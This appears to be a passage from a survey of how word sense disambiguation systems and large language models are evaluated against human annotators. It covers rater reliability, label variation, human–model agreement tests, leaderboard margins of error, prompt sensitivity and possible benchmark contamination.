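*SRCB at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, a language model fine-tuned to produce both a numerical score and text. Islam and Erana did no training and instead averaged the answers of several commercial models to three different prompts. On the development data, averaging ten models gave a correlation of 0.86, while the best single model reached 0.80. The three weakest models together did about as well as the best one alone.

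Averaging models' ratings suits this task because the target is itself an average, and different models' quirks partly cancel out, as different people's do. Averaging also produces values such as 3.4, which can separate items that a single model would rate equally. But averaging doesn't help if some of the models are poor. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) combined three large models with two small ones, and the best combinations reached a correlation of 0.724 and an accuracy of 0.797 on the test data. GPT-4o alone had reached 0.755 and 0.802.

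Their models did worst on the items people disagreed about, which made up 1,088 of the 2,280 training items. The prompt also matters. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.755 in Gehring and Roth's tests and 0.794 in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), which used a more structured prompt. Its correlation was slightly lower in the second paper (0.731). The competition took place in January 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

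The two human figures in the table come from raters who worked in 130 groups, each of which rated 30 items. Gehring and Roth compared every rater with the others in the same group, kept only the best rater's scores from each group, and averaged these over the groups. The figures therefore don't represent a typical person's score. Gehring and Roth call them an upper bound, but the winning system exceeds both.

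### How reliable an average of five ratings is

The average ratings limit the correlation a system can reach, because five other people would have produced slightly different averages, and no system can predict which five took part.

Suppose each rating is the sum of a true value for the item, which is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give, and random noise from the individual rater. The reliability of one rating, r, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true values:

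r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

Averaging n ratings divides the variance of the noise by n. The reliability of the average is therefore

Rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. A system that knew every true value would have a correlation of √Rₙ with the observed averages, and this is the ceiling.

For AmbiStory, the alpha of 0.506 is a reasonable estimate of r. With five raters,

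R₅ = (5 × 0.506) / (1 + 4 × 0.506) = 2.53 / 3.024 = 0.837,

and the ceiling is √0.837, or about 0.91. The winner's 0.86 is much closer to this than to 1. Dividing 0.86 by 0.915 gives an estimated correlation of 0.94 with the true values. These figures are approximate, because the formula is for ordinary correlations rather than Spearman's, and it assumes that all raters are equally noisy.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
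|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under the same assumptions, a typical rater's correlation with the average of four others would be √(r × R₄), or about 0.64, well below the 0.834 for the best rater in each group.

The ceiling also depends on which items are in the test. Removing the most clear-cut stories from AmbiStory would bring the true values closer together but leave the raters as noisy as before. Halving the variance of the true values would reduce r to 0.34 and the ceiling for five raters to 0.85. A benchmark of only ambiguous sentences therefore needs more raters than a mixed one to reach the same ceiling.

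### Predicting the disagreement itself

The CoMeDi shared task, which Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues ran in 2025, returned to comparing two uses of a word. Annotators had rated how closely related the word's meanings in two sentences were, on a four-point scale. In one subtask, systems predicted the median rating for each pair of sentences, and the organisers scored the predictions with Krippendorff's alpha. In the other, systems ranked the pairs by the average difference between annotators' ratings, and the organisers scored the rankings with Spearman's correlation.

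A few annotators are enough to roughly estimate the typical rating, but not how much people disagree. Suppose everyone is equally likely to rate each of two sentence pairs 3 or 4. Two annotators will then agree on a given pair half the time and differ by one point the other half. One pair may therefore show perfect agreement and the other clear disagreement, although people are equally divided over both. Even a system that predicted the true level of disagreement exactly would not match the ranking based on these ratings.

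### One defensible label or the whole distribution

Some researchers think benchmarks should stop reducing annotators' answers to one label. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that differences between annotators' labels are often information that researchers should keep, and gives word senses as one example. Plank prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the annotators can't all be right. Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for part of a dataset, and to compare a system's probabilities with the distribution of annotators' answers.

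Cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ, can measure how closely a system's probabilities match annotators' choices, where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose sense i and qᵢ is the probability the system gave it. Lower scores are better. If annotators split 60/40 over a sentence, a system that gives the two senses 60% and 40% scores 0.97, and one that gives them 95% and 5% scores 1.77. Accuracy would treat the two systems as equal, since both give the more popular sense the higher probability. Because the annotators disagree, the best possible score on this sentence is 0.97 rather than zero.

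Having few annotators can distort scores on these benchmarks too. Suppose 60% of readers would choose one sense of a word in a sentence and 40% would choose another. Three annotators will all choose the same sense 28% of the time, and when they do, a system that predicted the true split scores worse than one that was overconfident in that sense.

For lexEN, by contrast, Philippov and colleagues argue that an audited benchmark needs "a defensible single label". The leading models score within a point of one another, so a few labels can decide their order. Anyone who doubts a label should also be able to check who changed it and why. But Philippov and colleagues also publish every reviewer's choice and reasons, so that others can score systems against the variation in those choices.

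That is possible only for the items they reviewed, and the benchmark itself leaves out those on which no two reviewers agreed, which would be among the most interesting for studying variation. On the other hand, scoring against the whole distribution can reward mistakes. If one annotator in five had labelled "close ties" as drawn contests, a system would improve its cross-entropy by giving that sense a probability of 20%. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is still an open problem.

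It is also unclear whether researchers should discard items that annotators disagree on from training data. Plank cites work in which training only on items with high agreement made systems worse. Lopez de Lacalle and Agirre found that removing uncertain sentences raised scores by 0.6 points on average but lowered them for 9 of the 30 words.

The two sides agree that annotators' written reasons are worth collecting. For word senses, these reasons may be more useful than a few extra votes because they can show whether a dispute, like the one over "evidence", has a right answer.

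## Comparing models with people

Maru and colleagues cite three sources for the 80% agreement rate that WSD papers came to present as human performance: a 2002 article by Edmonds and Kilgarriff about the Senseval evaluations, the report on SemEval-2007's coarse-grained task, and Palmer and colleagues' study of fine and coarse senses.

Even as an agreement rate, 80% is a poor fit for ALL, the standard test. In Senseval-3, whose texts are part of ALL, annotators agreed on only 72.5% of the words. If 72.5% had become the accepted figure for "human performance", systems would have passed it by 2019, when GlossBERT scored 76.9 on ALL.

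Treating annotator agreement as human performance relies on the old assumption that agreement is a ceiling, although two annotators who agree on 80% of items may each be right on almost 90%. Once papers treated 80% as the limit, a system that exceeded it seemed to have beaten people. The 2020 paper on EWISER, a system that uses the links between WordNet's entries, has "Breaking through the 80% glass ceiling" in its title. EWISER seems to have needed extra training data to pass 80%, because Maru and colleagues measured 78.3 when they tested it without WordNet's sense-tagged glosses. ESCHER scored 80.7 in 2021. ConSeC then reached 82.0 with SemCor alone and 83.2 with the tagged glosses, according to Philippov and colleagues. In 2022, Maru and colleagues opened their paper by saying that systems had "finally attained estimated human performance", a view they went on to dispute.

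### Mistakes that readers would not make

Even if annotators agree 80% of the time and a model scores 80%, the annotators' disagreements can be very different from the model's errors. Maru and colleagues give the example "my aunt grows chestnuts", where one person might reasonably choose the tree sense and another the nut, but nobody would choose the colour. They argue that WSD would count as solved only if the remaining errors were like the choice between tree and nut.

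Systems that scored above 80% still made errors on sentences that annotators don't disagree about, even annotators who agree only 80% of the time overall. ESCHER, for example, labeled the banks' "strong wind" as moving air. Another system above 80%, built by Conia and Navigli, labeled "a couple" as "a small indefinite number" where it referred to a therapist's new clients.

GPT-4o has made similar mistakes. Meconi and colleagues sorted its errors by type, including gross misinterpretation. In a sentence where a stranger lost in thought "started to cross the street", GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise. Its other errors were milder. In a sentence about five men and women ringing church bells, for example, it took "men" to mean human beings in general.

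Coarse scoring gives a rough idea of how common the bad mistakes are, which these examples don't show. ESCHER is wrong on 18.6% of lexEN with fine senses and on 8.9% with Glite's groups, so nearly half of its errors confuse senses from different groups. GPT-5.5 is wrong on 4.4% and 1.3%, so less than a third of its errors are of that kind.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a model with people, researchers should test both on the same items, give both the same information, and grade both against the same labels. The people should not be the ones who wrote the labels, because when labels are decided by vote, an annotator's own vote makes the result more likely to match their answer.

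Few comparisons have met these conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that systems had overtaken people at understanding language. Many of these claims relied on SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of ten language tests. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them.

On seven of the tests, people answered only a sample of the items given to systems. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sample was 100 out of 3,245. A small random sample makes the human score imprecise, but it doesn't favour people or systems.

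A more serious problem is that the systems had more information than the people. The leading systems had trained on labelled examples from each task, often thousands, whereas people had at most a short practice session. A system trained on such examples partly learns how the annotators behaved, including their mistakes. In one item from a reading test, the gold labels mark "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A system might learn a pattern that predicts such labels, but a careful reader would have no way to predict them.

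Faulty labels can therefore make systems look better than they are and people look worse. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a check by Nangia and Bowman on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, which kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed. The comparison then shifted in people's favour by more than three points on average. On some of the tests, systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full set, even though unanimous items should be easier. The systems may have learned the quirks of the doubtful labels.

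A human baseline also depends on who takes the test and how their answers are combined. Chess programs had to beat Garry Kasparov, but the baselines for language tests often come from crowd workers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE test. Some baselines are the average score of individuals. Others are the score of a majority vote, which can be much higher because a vote cancels out many individual mistakes.

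Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and that the same flaws prevented anyone from claiming that people were still better.

### One expert and GPT-4o

The most direct comparison for WSD comes from Meconi and colleagues. On 400 random items from ALL_NEW, an expert in computational lexical semantics scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%, a difference of 35 items. Even if the two never missed the same item, the least favourable case for the expert, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

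This test does well on the first condition, because both sides answered the same randomly chosen items. It also used the same labels for both. It is less clear whether they had the same information. In the standard set-up GPT-4o read a single sentence, so an expert who could see the surrounding text would have had an advantage. That advantage was probably small, since GPT-4o did no better on the full test when the researchers gave it the neighbouring sentences.

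The labels may have favored the expert slightly. One linguist wrote the ALL_NEW corrections, and Roberto Navigli's research group in Rome produced both those corrections and the later comparison. An expert from the same circle might share the linguist's habits in applying WordNet, for example in how to treat an activity and its product. If so, the expert's 91.25% would be higher than an outside expert's score. However, some ALL_NEW labels are wrong, and any correct answers on those items would have lowered the expert's score.

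The human score is also imprecise because it comes from only one expert and 400 items. From sampling error alone, the expert's accuracy on the whole test could be from about 88% to 94%, and another expert might differ by more than that.

The comparison is also out of date, because newer models have closed the nine-point gap between GPT-4o and the expert. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score between 91.8% and 92.1% when graded with ALL_NEW labels on nearly the whole test. These scores aren't exactly comparable with the expert's because they leave out the 56 items that lexEN's reviewers removed, but restoring those items would lower them by about one point at most.

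The expert's 91.25% is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 95.6% on lexEN. GPT-5.5's score rose by almost four points when Philippov and colleagues replaced the labels, even though its answers stayed the same. Nobody has regraded the expert's answers with the new labels, so the expert's score might rise too.

### Three lexicographers and three models

For lexEN, a comparison of scores would have been unfair, because the three lexicographers' votes decided the labels. The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Of the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, 124 had unanimous votes and 183 had two votes out of three. On average, then, a reviewer matches the final label on

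(124 × 3 + 183 × 2) / (307 × 3) = 80%

of the items. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 average 66%. That looks like a lead of 14 points for people, but each reviewer helped to choose the answers.

Philippov and colleagues avoided this by testing whether a model agrees with a reviewer as often as two reviewers agree with each other, so that no vote counts towards its own result. The table gives the average kappa for each kind of pair on the 307 items. Chance agreement is very low in this version of kappa, so the figures are close to the raw percentage agreement.

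| Pair | Fine WordNet senses | Glite's coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A reviewer and GPT-5.5 | 0.544 | 0.807 |
| A reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.544 | 0.814 |
| A reviewer and Claude Fable 5 | 0.557 | 0.816 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With fine senses, agreement between models and reviewers is about 0.05 lower than agreement among reviewers. When the researchers resampled the items 10,000 times, the gap was between 0.007 and 0.092 in 95% of the samples, so it is probably real, though it could be very small. Most of the apparent 14-point lead disappears in this comparison. With coarse senses, agreement between a reviewer and a model averages 0.812, slightly above the 0.805 between two reviewers.

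People and models sometimes split between the same two senses of a word. In a manual for mathematical software, "the best thing we can do" is to realise how the program converts input. Two lexicographers and GPT-5.5 took "best" to mean most advisable, while the third lexicographer, Gemini and Claude took it as the plain superlative of "good".

How the items were chosen affects these numbers. An item stayed in the set only if at least two reviewers agreed on it, so at least one of the three pairs of reviewers always matches. The reviewers' agreement therefore could not fall below one third, while the models' agreement with reviewers had no such minimum. Removing the other 56 items raised the reviewers' kappa from 0.537, an increase larger than the gap between people and models. The removal may also have raised the models' agreement with reviewers, but there is no reason to expect an equal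 increase.

The 363 items were also ones where GPT-5.5 had disagreed with an earlier human label, which probably means they contain more model errors than other hard items do. Reviewers saw the models' preferred senses highlighted among the candidates, which could have drawn them towards the models' answers. Because these possible biases work in opposite directions, a fine-grained gap of 0.05 doesn't establish that lexicographers are better than models at choosing WordNet senses in general.

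### Testing for equality

The coarse result needs a different kind of test. The difference between 0.812 and 0.805 is not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that models and reviewers agree equally well. A study with ten items would rarely find a significant difference, even if the true difference were large.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that models and people differ by at least some margin, which researchers set in advance as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out that the models are worse by at least the margin, and whether the data rule out that they are better by at least the margin. If the data rule out both, the models and people count as equivalent. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely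 within the margin on either side of zero.

Philippov and colleagues set the margin in advance at 0.048, half the spread in kappa across pairs of reviewers, so a difference within the margin is small compared with the variation among those pairs. With Glite's senses, even the wider 95% interval, from −0.024 to +0.037, falls within the margin. The test also succeeds with CSI and WordNet's supersenses, where the models score 0.010 and 0.013 below the reviewers. It is inconclusive with WordNet Domains, which would need a margin of 0.09.

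The margin is the weakest part of the argument. If agreement had varied more between pairs of reviewers, the margin would have been wider and the test easier to pass, even though the reviewers' judgements would have been a poorer standard. The spread is also uncertain because three reviewers make only three pairs. The result depends somewhat on how kappa handles chance. When the researchers gave each item its own chance level, based on its number of candidate senses, the 95% interval ran from −0.038 to +0.058 and no longer fitted within the margin, although the estimated difference was still only 0.011, in the models' favour.

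On these items and with coarse senses, replacing a lexicographer with one of the three models would change the level of agreement very little. Similar agreement does not imply that the models are right as often as a careful expert would be.

### Why models agree with one another

The highest figure in the table is the 0.932 between models. The models' accuracy shows that this figure does not mean the models have found the right answers and the reviewers are the noisy ones.

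On the same items, with the same coarse senses, each model matches the label about 87% of the time, and any two models give the same answer on about 93% of the items. Since two models can both be right on at most 87%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 6%. Each model is wrong on about 13%, so any two share roughly half of their errors or more. If their errors were independent, they would agree on less than 78% of the items.

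Here "wrong" means different from the reviewers' majority answer, and the reviewers may have been mistaken in some cases. But there is an obvious reason to expect the models to make the same errors, since they were trained on overlapping text. With fine senses, all three models assigned the same sense to "negotiation" in the phrase about a negotiation text, and all three lexicographers rejected that sense.

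Shared errors also affect another of the paper's checks. Adding GPT-5.5 to the panel of three reviewers leaves Fleiss's kappa almost unchanged at 0.806, and adding Gemini as well raises it to 0.820. Most of the rise comes from the only one of the larger panel's ten pairs that consists of two models. Filling a panel with models could raise its agreement further without making its answers more accurate.

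### The Word-in-Context test

Lists of senses cause many of the difficulties in comparing models with people, and one well-known test doesn't use them. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context test, in which the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The answer is yes for "air" in "air pollution" and in a sentence about a window that lets in "some air", and no for "bed" in the bed of a river and the bed someone sleeps in. The answer is yes for half the pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

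WiC still depends on dictionaries. Its sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a dictionary of verbs. A word counts as having the same meaning in two sentences if both appear under the same sense.

Because WordNet's senses can be very close in meaning, the builders removed any pair whose two senses were directly linked in WordNet, came under the same broader term, or belonged to the same supersense. To check the effect of this filter, they gave two people 100 of the rejected pairs. The two scored 56% and 58%, barely better than guessing.

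On the pairs that remained, four people scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%. Their average of 80.0% matches the old figure for WSD, but unlike that figure, it came from testing people against gold labels. The four were not lexicographers and had no definitions to consult. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados treated the result as an upper bound on performance, but noted that people would have done much better with definitions.

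Two of the four annotators also shared 50 pairs, on which they agreed 80% of the time. If each was right on 80% of the pairs and their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). At that accuracy, 80% agreement implies that both contradicted the label on about a tenth of the pairs. Fifty pairs are too few to be sure, but we would expect this result if ordinary readers consistently disagreed with some of the dictionaries' distinctions.

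Tedeschi and colleagues found clear examples of such pairs. In one, a senator receives severe criticism from an opponent and a politician receives public criticism for a controversial stance. WiC labels the two uses of "criticism" as different in meaning. They also asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen to judge six pairs, and the majority disagreed with WiC's label on three. Eighteen people thought that "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but WiC labels the meanings as different. Overall, 52% of the answers matched the labels. Six pairs can't represent the whole test, but they show that some filtered items still depend on how a dictionary divides a word's meanings.

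WiC became one of SuperGLUE's ten tests, and one of the four on which people stayed ahead of the systems. The five leading systems in the 2023 comparison scored between 77.1% and 77.7% on all 1,400 test items, of which people answered only about a quarter. The human score was also an average of individuals, while most of the other SuperGLUE human baselines came from votes. A vote would probably have scored higher, so the systems may have been further behind than the published scores show. General models did worse at first, with ChatGPT scoring 64.6% without training for the task.

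Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, asked why the task is hard for language models. They suspected that a model without a list of senses cannot determine how fine a distinction the test requires. For example, a model may separate a social club from a club that makes administrative decisions, though the label treats both as an organised group. To avoid sentences that models might have memorised, they built two new sets of pairs, one with coarse senses of 20 words and one with fine WordNet senses. They tested six open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, all well behind the best current models.

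| | Best model, no senses listed | Best model, senses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse senses | 89.3% | 96.1% |
| Fine senses | 75.2% | 80.4% |

Listing the senses helped on both sets. The list also gives a model the word's possible meanings, so the improvement doesn't come only from knowing how finely to divide them. But the pattern of errors supports the researchers' explanation. On the coarse set, without a list or written reasoning, the models drew too many distinctions, recognising 94% of the pairs with different meanings but only 56% of those with the same meaning.

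Zhou and colleagues then had people examine 140 of the models' errors on the fine set. The annotators judged that the model had been right in 76 cases and had misread the word in only 19. The figure of 76 may be too high, because the annotators read the model's explanation before judging it and may have found it persuasive. They also looked only at answers scored as wrong, so they could not catch answers scored as right because of a bad label.

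No human score exists for the new sets. The best model's 80.4% on fine senses is not directly comparable with the 80.0% scored by WiC's original annotators, because the two figures come from different sentence pairs and the model had WordNet's definitions to choose from.

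## When a difference on a leaderboard means something

On lexEN, GPT-5.5 scores 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scores 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94.9%. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude is 19 of the 4,861 items. A different sample of sentences or a slightly different prompt could erase a lead that small, and even a lead that survived those changes may come from something other than a better understanding of word meaning.

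### The margin of error on one score

A benchmark contains only a small sample of the sentences it could have contained, so part of any score is luck. Suppose a system's true accuracy is p. Each item adds 1 to its total with probability p and otherwise adds nothing, which gives the item a variance of p(1 − p). With n independent items, the variance of the total is np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is therefore

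SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 95% score on 4,861 items is √(0.95 × 0.05/4,861) = 0.0031, or 0.31 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin is 0.6 points either way. Lower scores and smaller tests have wider margins.

| Test | Items | Score | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexEN | 4,861 | 95% | 0.6 |
| lexEN | 4,861 | 80% | 1.1 |
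| SemEval-2007 | 455 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 42D | 370 | 77% | 4.3 |
| lexEN's reviewed items | 307 | 66% | 5.3 |

Philippov and colleagues compute their margins with a bootstrap instead of a formula. A program draws 4,861 items at random from the test, allowing repeats, and rescores the system on them. After many draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For GPT-5.5, the interval runs from 95.0% to 96.2%, which matches the formula's result.

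Both methods treat the items as independent, but the items come from only 23 documents. A system that misreads a recurring word in an article about bell-ringing may get several items wrong at once. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per document (about 211 here) and ρ is the correlation between items in the same document. Even a correlation of 0.01 would triple the variance and widen the margin from 0.6 points to 1.1.

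### Comparing two systems on the same items

Checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap wastes information because it ignores that both systems answered the same items. Only the items that exactly one system got right provide evidence about which is better. If, out of n items, system A alone is right on b and system B alone on c, then A's lead in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

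The published interval implies that GPT-5.5 and Claude differ in this way on about 190 items, with GPT-5.5 right on roughly 105 of them and Claude on 86. If the two models were equally good, each of these items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five. The p-values below come from McNemar's test, which is based on this reasoning. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which rescores both systems on each random draw of items.

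| Comparison | Lead in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | −0.14 to 0.95 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.08 to 1.28 | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.29 | −0.31 to 0.89 | 0.38 |

Comparing the models item by item reduces the margin of error because they share many errors. If their errors were unrelated, GPT-5.5 and Claude would differ on about 427 items, and the margin of error on the lead would be 0.8 points rather than 0.55.

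GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini is significant at the usual 5% level, but it is one of three comparisons. Three independent tests of equally good systems would produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 1.7%, and none of the three leads is significant at that level.

The models may still differ. A test with this much noise would miss a true lead of half a point more often than not. To detect a lead of 0.39 points four times out of five, lexEN would need about 19,000 items, even without correction for multiple tests.

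The intervals also don't account for wrong gold labels. Among the items that no lexicographer reviewed, 51 have labels that at least four of five other model families reject. Correcting any wrong labels among these could eliminate GPT-5.5's lead of 19 items.

### The lexEN leaderboard

Philippov and colleagues also run SenseBench, a public leaderboard with 57 models. Each row below shows the best run of one model family. The runs are from June and July 2026, so newer models are not included.

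| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 95.0–96.2 | $10,700 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2 | 94.6–95.8 | $14,555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 94.3–95.5 | $7,227 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4 | 92.7–94.0 | $368 |
| GLM-5 | 93.4 | 92.7–94.1 | $3,333 |
| Kimi k2.7 Code | 93.3 | 92.6–94.0 | $2,565 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.1 | 92.4–93.8 | $2,583 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.4 | 91.7–93.2 | $1,984 |
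| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6 | 86.6–88.5 | $1,062 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 77.2 | 76.0–78.4 | $49 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0 | 62.7–65.3 | $6 |

The Claude score combines answers from two models. The provider's safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5's answers to 297 items, nearly all in two documents, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. The substitution hardly affects the total, since Claude Fable 5 scored 95.3% on the items it answered itself.

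The four models between 93.1% and 93.4% are effectively tied. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.2 points over Gemma 4 31B is real by any of these tests, but it may not be worth the price. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma scores 92.4% for $35 per million items. Labelling a billion words would cost about $35,000 with Gemma and $10.7 million with GPT-5.5.

Far fewer items are enough to rank models that differ a lot. A few hundred will separate Phi 4 Mini from Mistral Small, but not GPT-5.5 from Claude. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) built tests in English, Spanish and Basque from dictionary definitions. Its rankings of a wide range of models closely matched those from Word-in-Context tests and were stable with a small number of examples.

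### Scores from different studies

These calculations assume that one team tested both systems in the same way. Published scores for language models usually come from different teams, whose tests differ in sense inventory, test items, answer format, metric and model version. *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Basile, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) used XL-WSD, a multilingual test set with senses from BabelNet. The table lists its English results alongside those of Meconi and colleagues and those of a study by Yae and others that Navigli summarises.

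| | Basile and colleagues | Meconi and colleagues | Yae and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | BabelNet | WordNet | BabelNet |
| Items | 6,605, all ambiguous | 4,917, all ambiguous | About 800 |
| Form of answer | Number of an option | Full text of a definition | Choice from a list |
| Metric | Accuracy, then F1 | F1 | Accuracy |
| Best model | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, with three examples | GPT-4 |
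| Best score | 82.2, then 86.5 | 83.2 | 70.4 |

Basile and colleagues report two scores for the same small fine-tuned model. It chose the right option for 82.2% of the ambiguous words. Its score rose to 86.5 when they compared it with earlier systems using XL-WSD's official scoring program, which also counts words with only one sense. On ambiguous words alone, the model is a point behind the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 83.2, but using the 86.5 would make it seem to be ahead. Even the comparison on ambiguous words is rough, because the two tests have different items and XL-WSD predates the 2022 label corrections.

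GPT-4o's lead of almost 13 points over GPT-4 is even harder to interpret. GPT-4o is a newer model, but it was also tested on different items and with a different list of senses, and nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

Papers also omit details needed to interpret a score when they quote one another. Philippov and colleagues quote a 2023 result for GPT-3.5 as a macro-averaged F1 of 73.3, while Navigli gives it as roughly 70% F1 without saying which average. OpenCodePapers' public leaderboard, *Word sense disambiguation on supervised*, lists SANDWiCH, which uses BabelNet, in the same table as GlossGPT, which prompts GPT-4 with worked examples, and ConSeC, which was trained on labelled text.

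Evaluators also have to choose how to match a model's reply to a sense. Meconi and colleagues ask the model for the definition itself and take the candidate definition that shares the most words with the reply as its answer. In a sample they checked by hand, this matched the model's intended choice more than 99.9% of the time. They criticise *On Functional Competence of LLMs for Linguistic Disambiguation* (Kibria, Dipta and Adnan, 2024) for having no reliable way to handle replies that ignore the required format. Without one, a model may lose points for its formatting rather than for its choice of sense.

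Different set-ups sometimes give similar results. Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, scored 55.9% in Basile and colleagues' test and 58.8% on lexEN. Philippov and colleagues take this as a sign that their program doesn't inflate scores. The similarity is reassuring, but it comes from a single model, and several differences between the set-ups could have cancelled out.

### Prompts, effort and the order of options

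The wording of the prompt can change which model comes first, even on the same items. Meconi and colleagues tried 20 prompts on SemEval-2007, and the best and worst were about five points apart when averaged over six models. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ranged from 31.2 to 52.5, and GPT-4o from 66.8 to 72.1. Part of GPT-4o's spread is chance, since the highest and lowest of 20 scores on 455 items would differ by a few points even if the prompts were equally good.

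GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V3 with 18 of the 20 prompts, tied with one and lost with one. Its lead ranged from −1.3 to 6.6 points. A team that tried only one prompt could have reported a large gap, a small one or none. For their main tests, Meconi and colleagues used the prompt with the best average, which was not the best for every model.

SenseBench fixes its prompts in advance and treats scores as comparable only if they come from the same prompt. Its short prompt gives a model the sentence and the definitions, with at most one example for each definition. The long prompt adds neighbouring sentences, synonyms and more examples. Gemma 4 31B leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 92.5% to 91.8% with the short prompt, but trails it by 93.4% to 94.2% with the long one.

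To find out which additions help, Philippov and colleagues added them to the short prompt one at a time, using two Gemma models:

- Neighbouring sentences raised accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points.
- Synonyms raised it by 0.5 to 0.7 points and cost almost nothing.
- WordNet's sense keys added 0.3 points at most, although they made the larger model 45% more expensive to run.
- Requiring the answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of as a plain number lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

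The JSON result is the most informative because the answer format has nothing to do with word meaning, yet it changed the score by more than the gap between the top three models. The test covered only the two Gemma models, so the effect on others may differ.

Many models also let the user choose how much they reason before answering. GPT-5.5 scores 95.0% at its lowest setting and 95.6% at its highest, at about twice the cost. The small GPT-5 Nano rises from 77.0% to 84.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5 drops by 0.4 points. The leaderboard uses each model's best run, which slightly favours models with more settings, because the best of four noisy scores tends to be higher than a single score. At the high setting, the highest that all three offer, GPT-5.5 scores 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 94.2%.

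The order of the candidate senses has little effect on the leading models' accuracy. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses for five recent models, four had no clear change in accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 0.76 points. The models chose the first option about 58% of the time when the most frequent sense was listed first, but only 23% of the time after shuffling, because they mostly chose the same sense wherever it appeared in the list.

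They did not always follow it. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on about 4% of items, or 200, which is ten times its lead over Claude. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and some of those answers might have changed anyway on a second run of the same prompt.

### Whether models have seen the answers

The ALL and ALL_NEW labels are public, so language models may have trained on them. Philippov and colleagues argue that their corrections provide a check on this, because a model that had memorised the public labels would repeat the old answers and lose points when the labels changed. Instead, GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5.

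For GPT-5.5 this is weak evidence, because the lexicographers reviewed only the items where it disagreed with the public labels. It would have agreed with any label it had memorised, so that item would not have been reviewed. The check works better for Claude Fable 5, which had no part in choosing the items. It gained 177 and lost 17.

Those 17 losses give a rough limit on how much memorisation could have helped. Claude repeated the old label on at most 17 of the 211 corrected items, or 8%. If it was as likely to memorise these labels as any others, it memorised at most about 8% of the test. Memorising a label helps only where the model would otherwise be wrong, which is about 5% of the time. The benefit is therefore at most about 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points. That is negligible relative to a score of 95%, but as large as the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5.

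The argument also applies only to the labels. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned the correct use of a word from a similar sentence elsewhere, or from WordNet's examples. People learn words in much the same way, so whether that counts as cheating is debatable.

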